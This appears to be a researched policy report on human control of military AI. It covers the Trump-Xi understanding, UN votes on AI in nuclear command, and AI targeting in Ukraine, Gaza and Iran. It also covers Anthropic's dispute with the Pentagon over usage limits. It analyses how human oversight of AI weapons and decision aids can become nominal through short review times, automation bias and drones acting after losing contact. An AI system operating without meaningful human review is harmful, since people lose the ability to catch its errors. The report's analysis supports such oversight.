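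Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent discussed the meeting on the American channel CNBC, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

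Bessent spoke as if these phrases meant the same thing, but they would produce very different rules.

| Situation | If the rule covers "any military decisions" | If it covers "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| AI orders a nuclear launch on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI starts a bombing campaign on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A general orders an offensive, and AI drones then choose their own targets | Forbidden, unless a person takes part in each choice | Probably allowed |
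| An AI-guided ship's gun fires by itself at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An AI drone on patrol sinks a rival's warship without asking anyone | Forbidden | Depends on what counts as major |

On the broad reading, the presidents would have banned most of the weapons that diplomats were arguing about in Geneva that same week, while the American delegation there was opposing binding rules. Trump is very unlikely to have meant this, so the narrow reading is probably closer to whatever the two men said. But the narrow reading seems to leave out the warship, because firing one torpedo is a small action by most measures, even though it could start a war between nuclear powers.

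The word "involved" also asks for less than "control". A person who presses a button when the software says so is involved.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and to prevent security risks, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This line does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. It is therefore broader than Bessent's wording, since it also covers civilian AI, but weaker as a commitment.

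The Straits Times and Rediff base their accounts of the agreement on Bessent's interview and quote no joint text. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, who would monitor it or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved in military decisions*. A verbal understanding can still influence the people who took part in it. But if a Chinese or American system attacked on its own, the other government might have no agreed text to cite, and the accused government could deny having promised what Bessent described.

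The circumstances suggest that neither side was ready to write much down. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, shows that they still disagreed about rules in general. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right about a rule against machines starting wars, but a government that suspects its rival of trying to cripple its AI industry has less reason to accept a detailed text from that rival.

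### Why the nuclear powers rejected a UN resolution

In 2025 the UN General Assembly took up a text on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, computers and links a government uses to detect an attack and send launch orders. Mexico proposed the text, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. UN General Assembly records list Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear powers once tested bombs, among the other original sponsors.

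The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear weapons systems that use AI until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI will not start a decision to use the weapons by itself, and to report to international forums on how they carry out those policies. It quotes both the Biden-Xi statement and the British and French pledge.

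The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Argentina, Britain, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted for it, but seven endorse the principle of human control.

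Counting abstentions, 69 per cent voted for the resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, compared with 94 per cent for the general resolution on military AI that day. The result looks more like that day's vote on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 119 states supported. But 45 states opposed the treaty resolution and only 12 abstained, whereas most of the states reluctant to support the human control resolution abstained. Many governments that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons apparently did not want to vote against human control. Japan said it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, which carries a report by the broadcaster NHK.

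Britain, France and the United States gave one reason for their votes. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, says that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It then repeats their 2022 pledge almost word for word. The complaint has some basis, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. The resolution does not mention that AI might also help an officer recognise a false alarm.

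Their objection probably went further. The 2022 pledge covers "critical" actions, and the three governments decide which actions those are. The resolution covers the whole command network, which could include a program that routes messages or schedules radar repairs. It would also lead other states to ask the nuclear powers to describe how they keep control. Governments that keep nearly everything about these systems secret had a clear motive to refuse, even if they meant their own promise.

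RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that Russia considered a General Assembly debate premature before the nuclear-armed states had discussed the subject among themselves, and that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. It also reports that Pakistan thought the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose. Russia's point would be stronger if the nuclear-armed states were holding such a discussion, but the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the main nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle.

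For supporters, the resolution was part of the case for disarmament. Zimbabwe's *Explanation of the Vote* (2025) says that its vote in favour did not authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that humans must have total control of these weapons until states eliminate them. This helps explain the nuclear powers' suspicion. They were willing to promise human control as responsible owners of nuclear weapons, but less so in a text whose first line calls for eliminating them.

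### The subject in 2026

The NPT's review conference gave the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers a chance to turn their separate promises into a common one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by warning that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). After four weeks the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. The disputes described in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) concerned Iran, North Korea and the American and Russian arsenals, so disagreement over AI probably did not cause the failure. Only the national reports remain, in which the United States, Russia and France each described their own policy.

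India abstained on the 2025 resolution but later moved closer to a clear pledge. In February 2026 its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times (2026). Like China, India chose wording that covers the decision but not the warning systems.

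The 2025 resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, though it is unclear whether members have voted on it again. On 4 December 2026, the 75 states now party to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

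### Three minutes to check a warning

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data into an assessment that five missiles are on their way. An officer has three minutes to approve or reject it. If the officer approves, the assessment goes to the president, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

This arrangement complies with the Biden-Xi statement because the president still decides, and it would comply even without the officer. The 2022 pledge is stricter because it also covers actions critical to informing the decision, and approving the warning is plainly one of them. The officer is involved in that action, but whether the officer has control depends on what he or she can do in three minutes.

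To judge whether an alarm is real, the officer needs to know how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose the system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm in ten years, or on about one day in 3,650. If the chance of a surprise attack in quiet times is one in a thousand per year, the officer can expect one false alarm and a hundredth of a real attack over ten years, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a hundred, and the same alarm would then have about a 97 per cent chance of being real.

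The message on the screen could be identical in both cases. The difference is a political judgement about the adversary, which the system may not have made and the officer has no time to make. The error rate is also a guess. RSIS points out that very little data exists for training or testing such systems, so one that performs well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. It adds that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a person's, which makes an officer under pressure more likely to accept it.

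People have overruled a warning in such conditions. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. An officer whose AI has already combined satellite and radar data into one assessment may lack Petrov's independent evidence and his knowledge of how the system might fail.

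The officer's role also depends on what happens if the three minutes run out. If the assessment stops until the officer approves it, the officer is "in the loop". If it goes to the president unless the officer objects, the officer is only "on the loop", able to interrupt an automatic process. The Arms Control Association takes these definitions from the Pentagon's rules for weapons, under which a weapon has someone in the loop only if a person selects and authorises its targets. By these definitions, the second arrangement would seem to break the American pledge, but no government has said whether it applies them to warnings.

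So the officer's approval satisfies the wording of every pledge, but it serves the purpose of the 2022 pledge only if the officer can realistically refuse. An armed force could test this by including false alarms in its exercises. If officers approved all of them, their involvement would be a formality. Worse, the president might trust a warning more because an officer had approved it, while the officer had approved it expecting the president to catch any mistake.

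The UN resolution comes closest to addressing this problem. It expresses concern about shorter response times and bias towards trusting machines, but it does not set a minimum time or specify what an officer must be able to see. CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which considers the resolution an advance because it draws attention to how AI could cause escalation before anyone reaches the final decision.

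### Why rivals can agree on this rule

An accidental nuclear war would destroy the state that started it as well as its rival, so governments have a reason to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons whatever the other side does. Unlike in the stag hunt, a state loses little by restraining itself alone. If Russia let a machine decide on nuclear launches, the United States would gain little by copying it and would add a second way for a war to start by accident. A government that sees the choice this way can promise human control without first trusting its rival.

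Leaders also have a personal interest in the rule, because a president who lets a machine make the decision gives up the greatest power of the office. The three allies' phrase "sovereign decisions" and China's aim of preventing "unauthorized actions" suggest that governments want protection from their own systems and subordinates as much as from those of an enemy.

Keeping nuclear launches under human control sacrifices little militarily, but some strategists think the loss is real. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that retaliates after they are dead. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, although former Soviet officers say a small crew in a bunker would still have had to decide whether to launch. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles were leaving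 the president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response. Submarines weaken this argument because they can survive a first strike and wait for orders. Countries without a secure submarine force have more reason to want automated retaliation.

Vague wording allows governments to agree despite their remaining differences. Each can endorse "human control" and keep its present system, as Russia can with its "decisive role". The rule also does not lock in any country's lead, provided that it covers only the final decision. A text that also covers the AI that processes warnings affects a technology in which the United States and China are competing, and the Western powers began to speak of AI's benefits when a text went that far.

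### The case that the statements change nothing

The pledges were easy to make, and for the same reasons it is hard to show that they have had any effect. No nuclear-armed state has announced a plan to let AI decide on a launch, so the pledges may only describe what governments would have done anyway. They contain no agreed definitions, and a foreign government cannot inspect the software. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, finds that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit even the broader UN text.

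Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, is more mixed in his 2019 article *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* He draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build institutions around them, and that organised groups of experts can start the process. The human-control pledge partly fits this account. In 2021 an American commission on AI recommended that the main powers affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that Washington discuss the matter with Moscow and Beijing. The allies' pledge followed in 2022 and the Biden-Xi statement in 2024. Unlike the nuclear norms, however, the pledge is not backed by treaties or inspectors.

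Maas is more pessimistic about human control. He applies the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. A person added at the end depends on the same faulty information, so Maas considers assurances of meaningful human control largely inadequate. His argument is strongest against a pledge that covers only the final decision, since a false warning has done most of its damage by then. It applies less to a pledge that gives officers separate sensors and more time.

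Some evidence suggests that governments take the words seriously. They chose them carefully, and RSIS infers from the nuclear powers' votes that those states want to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. Officials who oppose automatic launch systems can also cite the allies' pledge. An American general who proposed such a system would have to explain why it did not contradict a promise made under two presidents and a policy endorsed by Congress.

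That effect is real but modest, and it depends on having a text to cite. For nuclear weapons, Chinese and American officials can cite ten words from the November 2024 sentence. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity, including operations in which acting faster than a person can decide might bring an advantage, but the only source officials can cite for it is an interview.

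## Use of military AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In November 2026 Bessent said that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. By then the United States had used AI to help choose targets in Iran, Israel had used software to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine was flying drones that could finish an attack after their pilots lost contact. All three governments could say that a person had been involved. Some scholars argue that routines like these shape what states consider acceptable before diplomats agree on a text.

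### The argument that practice makes norms

The norms that Finnemore and Sikkink study begin with people who argue for them. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) contend that armed forces can also create norms by developing, testing and using weapons, without any public debate. Their argument has five steps.

1. A norm is any standard of appropriate action, including a standard of what works. Armed forces follow "procedural" norms, such as efficiency and obedience, as well as "fundamental" norms of law and morality.
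2. Procedural norms grow out of routine. If armed forces use a weapon in the same way often enough, that becomes the way to do things.
3. Autonomy offers military advantages, such as faster decisions and no radio link for an enemy to jam. Once one armed force adopts it, others feel pressure to follow.
4. What is efficient can come to seem right. Drone strikes spared American troops, and 75 per cent of American voters in a 2013 poll approved of them.
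5. Procedural norms can therefore change what fundamental norms mean. States may go on promising human control while the weapons they already use determine how much control that is.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss point to air defence systems, which have had autonomous features for decades. The crew may have only seconds to overrule such a system, yet armies count this as human supervision. Bode (2023) adds in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that such weapons have already shaped how states think about human control.

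The strongest objection is that people can do something routinely and still consider it wrong. Many governments torture prisoners, but nearly all of them deny it, which suggests that the norm against torture survives. Finnemore and Sikkink separate a norm's existence from compliance with it for much the same reason. Bode and Huelss reject that separation, but they admit that the practices they describe are far from customary law, which requires consistent conduct by many states and a belief that the law demands or permits it.

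Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the view that unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War undermined agreed norms. Germany, Britain and the United States had all accepted rules against sinking merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken those rules, but it did not base his sentence on this, because the British and American navies had done similar things. Common practice had made the rule very hard to enforce, though the conduct was still unlawful.

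An established practice can also be reversed, as when campaigners stigmatised landmines, which armies had considered normal for decades. To judge whether a practice is becoming a norm, we need to know what governments say about it as well as how often they do it. A government that openly defends a use of AI helps make it acceptable.

### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack

Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Ukraine's main response is "target lock", in which a person selects a target on a screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test of the Lupynis, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. After the pilot selected a moving car and let go of the control stick, the drone flew to the car by itself.

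Target lock is now common. Trench Art, a publication that follows the war, reports that it spread to short-range drones in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026. UNIAN reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all systems on the battlefield still largely keep a person in the loop. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, also found that AI-enabled drones on both sides needed an operator to identify targets.

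The best evidence therefore shows a person choosing the target and software completing the attack, but the person may be unable to call it off. The Lupynis drone can fly the last 500 metres by itself, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. If the drone's link to the pilot had failed and a civilian ran up to the target vehicle in that time, the pilot could not stop the attack.

Some drones appear to identify targets without an operator. Ukraine says that drones that lost their signal during its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads triggered automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, but by this account software made the final identification. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where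 it searches for and identifies a target on its own. A developer working for Ukraine's National Guard says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides are capable of more autonomy but do not use it widely.

The evidence that machines have already chosen people to kill is weaker. Small Wars Journal, an American military publication, repeats a report that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers for the first time. That conflicts with *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, which found that systems in Ukraine did not typically find, select and attack targets independently. The technology has advanced since then, so the report may be true, but it remains an allegation. Ukrainian military intelligence's 2025 claim that Russia's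 V2U drone can search for and select its own targets is also an allegation, though it is based on captured drones.

### Gaza: software that recommends targets

In Gaza, the Israeli military used software to help select targets, which it then struck with conventional weapons. In November 2023 it publicly described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, that rapidly produces recommendations for an intelligence analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the military once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 in a day.

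A second system, Lavender, is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

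In both accounts a person approves the target, but the amount of work involved is very different. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If one name in ten were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. An officer working at that speed would be involved in every decision but could correct hardly any of the errors.

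Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, says American technology companies helped Israel track targets, and that a sharp rise in civilian deaths fuelled fears that these tools had contributed. The rise does not prove that they did. Israeli officers told +972 that commanders had allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Commanders set that limit themselves, and more accurate software would not have changed it.

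### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

American officials have said much more about using AI in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), they said that the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. Maven combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It then suggests which unit should strike a target and how, and a commander can select the target and the strike by clicking on a screen.

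Accounts of the role of Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, rely largely on unnamed sources. Klare reports that Maven had included Claude since late 2024. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. The Soufan Center (2026), an American research organisation, reports that the military used Claude hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

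Officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each review took one officer half an hour, 22 officers working eight-hour shifts could review that many, so the pace alone does not prove that the reviews were superficial. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need to know how many officers did the work, what information they had and how often they rejected a target.

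On the first day, an American missile struck a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the site had been included in an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error. Klare considers AI's role unclear.

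These explanations are compatible, because software using an outdated map can repeat the map's mistake, and an officer checking the result against the same map will not notice. Bode warns in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that the person in the loop may lack the awareness needed to judge a situation, and that designers settle much of this before anyone uses the system.

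### What American policy now permits

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Broadband Breakfast reports that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 to reflect AI's growing capabilities. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons.

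*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

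Both statements can be true, since one describes the present and the other a possible future. But doctrine guides training and purchasing, so this revision is better evidence of what the armed forces expect to do than an official's assurance is.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and field autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command does not exist yet. Congress must approve it, and the target date is 1 October 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*). Until then, Project Agincourt will bring soldiers and companies together to develop systems quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders issued the deadlines two months after the announcement.

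The command might not reduce human control, because many of the systems it would buy may be remotely piloted or use autonomy only to navigate. But Hegseth also wants each service to create career paths in autonomous warfare, and training for them could teach officers to see delegating to machines as normal.

Russia and Ukraine have separate military branches for unmanned systems. China has planned since at least 2019 for what it calls intelligentised warfare, and it displayed combat drones and armed ground robots at a parade in September 2025. But it has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how much its commanders would leave to machines in battle.

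### How wartime use affects distrust

Governments have been open about some of these practices. American commanders praise Maven's speed, Israel announced the Gospel, and Ukraine's defence ministry advertises drones that guide themselves to a target. None of the three says that machines should choose whom to kill, and the United States and Israel insist that people decide. This supports the objection to Bode and Huelss, because the older norm still constrains what governments are willing to say. Bode herself notes in a 2025 paper for the Dutch think tank HCSS that human control has become a recognised principle across international initiatives.

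The fifth step of their argument is more plausible. A pilot who cannot recall a drone and an officer who clicks through a list of recommendations are both exercising human control, according to their governments. If other armed forces adopt the same routines, a treaty that requires human control may permit all of them.

States' distrust of each other's compliance is likely to grow. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that a drone that works without a data link may leave no operator log or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Jamming, which gives armies a reason to use autonomy, can therefore also remove the evidence of how they used it. It is also a small step from a drone that flies itself to a target to one that chooses the target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that the same kinds of software can do both.

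Azhnyuk also argued that Ukraine will lose if it insists on human control, which can take minutes or longer, while Russia lets AI make decisions in microseconds. This resembles a stag hunt, and a verified rule that bound both sides could in principle address this concern. But a drone that resists jamming is useful whatever drones the enemy uses, which looks more like the prisoner's dilemma.

The use of military AI in these wars also gives states reason to distrust the motives behind a rule, which makes them less likely to accept it. Al-Monitor quoted a speaker at a Palantir event who described "a have, have-not world" and said it was important for the West to have capabilities that others lacked. Governments without such systems could reasonably suspect that a voluntary American standard would not limit that advantage. Ukraine has the opposite worry, that a ban promoted by countries at peace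 could take away a defence it needs more than they do.

### What a prohibition would still exclude

The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons could become a ban on weapons that nobody can control, which some governments may find easier to accept. The ICRC has also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and the two bans would affect current uses of military AI differently.

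| Use | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Ban on weapons that nobody can control |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot locks a drone onto a vehicle | Allowed | Allowed, unless control means being able to call it off |
| A drone searches an area for vehicles | Probably allowed, although people may be inside | Depends on limits of time and area |
| A drone or ground robot searches for soldiers and attacks them | Forbidden | Depends on limits of time and area |
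| Software recommends a target and an officer orders the strike | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore prohibit little or nothing that these states have been reliably shown to depend on. It would mainly prevent the next step, which is robots that fire at people by themselves. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and The Strategist, an Australian publication, says Ukraine is adding AI that helps them detect enemy soldiers. The ban would not apply if a person still decides whether to fire. Governments will find the ban much harder to accept once their soldiers depend on robots that fire by themselves, so its supporters have a reason to seek agreement before then.

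How much a ban on uncontrollable weapons would prohibit depends on how it defines control. If control required that a person could always stop an attack, the ban would cover target lock whenever jamming cut the operator's link, and Ukraine would almost certainly refuse it. If control only required a person to choose the target in advance, the ban would not change current practice.

Neither ban would affect Maven or the Israeli systems, because these systems recommend targets rather than attack them. Yet such software may have influenced many more strikes than autonomous drones have. A rule covering this software would have to regulate how officers review its recommendations, for example by requiring them to check against recent information that the software had not used. At Minab, that could have been a current photograph of the site.

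## Limits that AI companies set on military use

Claude, the AI model that American forces reportedly used against Iran, came with a contract that forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Its maker, Anthropic, had written both limits into its usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model. These limits were stricter than the American declaration on military AI, which prohibits nothing. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the limits. The company refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

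### What Anthropic's contract forbade

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its policy for military customers, who could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Only the two prohibitions were still in dispute.

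Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, because AI can combine scattered data that the government buys legally into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to power them. But he said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The limit on weapons was therefore a judgement about the technology of 2026, so Rosert and Sauer's warning about bans based on inaccuracy applies to it.

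Both limits were narrow. Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the surveillance limit did not protect Indonesians or Brazilians. The weapons limit did not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once the Pentagon had installed a model on its own networks, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what officers typed into it. The limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, as a treaty without inspections depends on its parties keeping theirs.

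The Pentagon objected to the principle of such limits as well as their content. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Pirate Wires that he had found 25 pages of prohibitions in the original terms, including one on planning strikes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

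That argument has force, because nobody elected Anthropic, and Michael says its leaders once told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agreed to in advance, because the Pentagon had signed contracts containing these limits and was free to buy from someone else.

### Two designations and two court rulings

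On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

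Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump announced the federal ban, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's opinion in detail.

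| | Designation under a procurement law known as section 3252 | Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone manipulating a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
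| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Position in late November | Set aside | In force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought this irrelevant. Anthropic could not access a model already in service, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need those versions. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

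This reasoning applies well beyond contracts. Companies mainly use training to make models refuse dangerous requests, so under this interpretation a built-in refusal can itself be a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

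The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two in the court record.

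The courts may protect a company from punishment for refusing to sell, but even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the military from doing what the company forbids if someone else will supply the software. The San Francisco ruling left the government free to choose another supplier, as National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* points out.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Other companies were willing to supply it, and two of the largest had already relaxed their own rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated accepted norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Each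 company made the change by editing a web page and did not owe outsiders the formal notice and explanation that a state must give when it leaves the landmine treaty.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Trump banned Anthropic. It published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google signed its own agreement in April, one day after more than 580 employees urged it to refuse, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays reporting on how Google's terms differ from OpenAI's.

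| | Anthropic's limits, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without such oversight |
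| Control over safeguards | Built in by training; the company cannot change a deployed model | The company runs the model and its safeguards | The company adjusts safety settings at the government's request |

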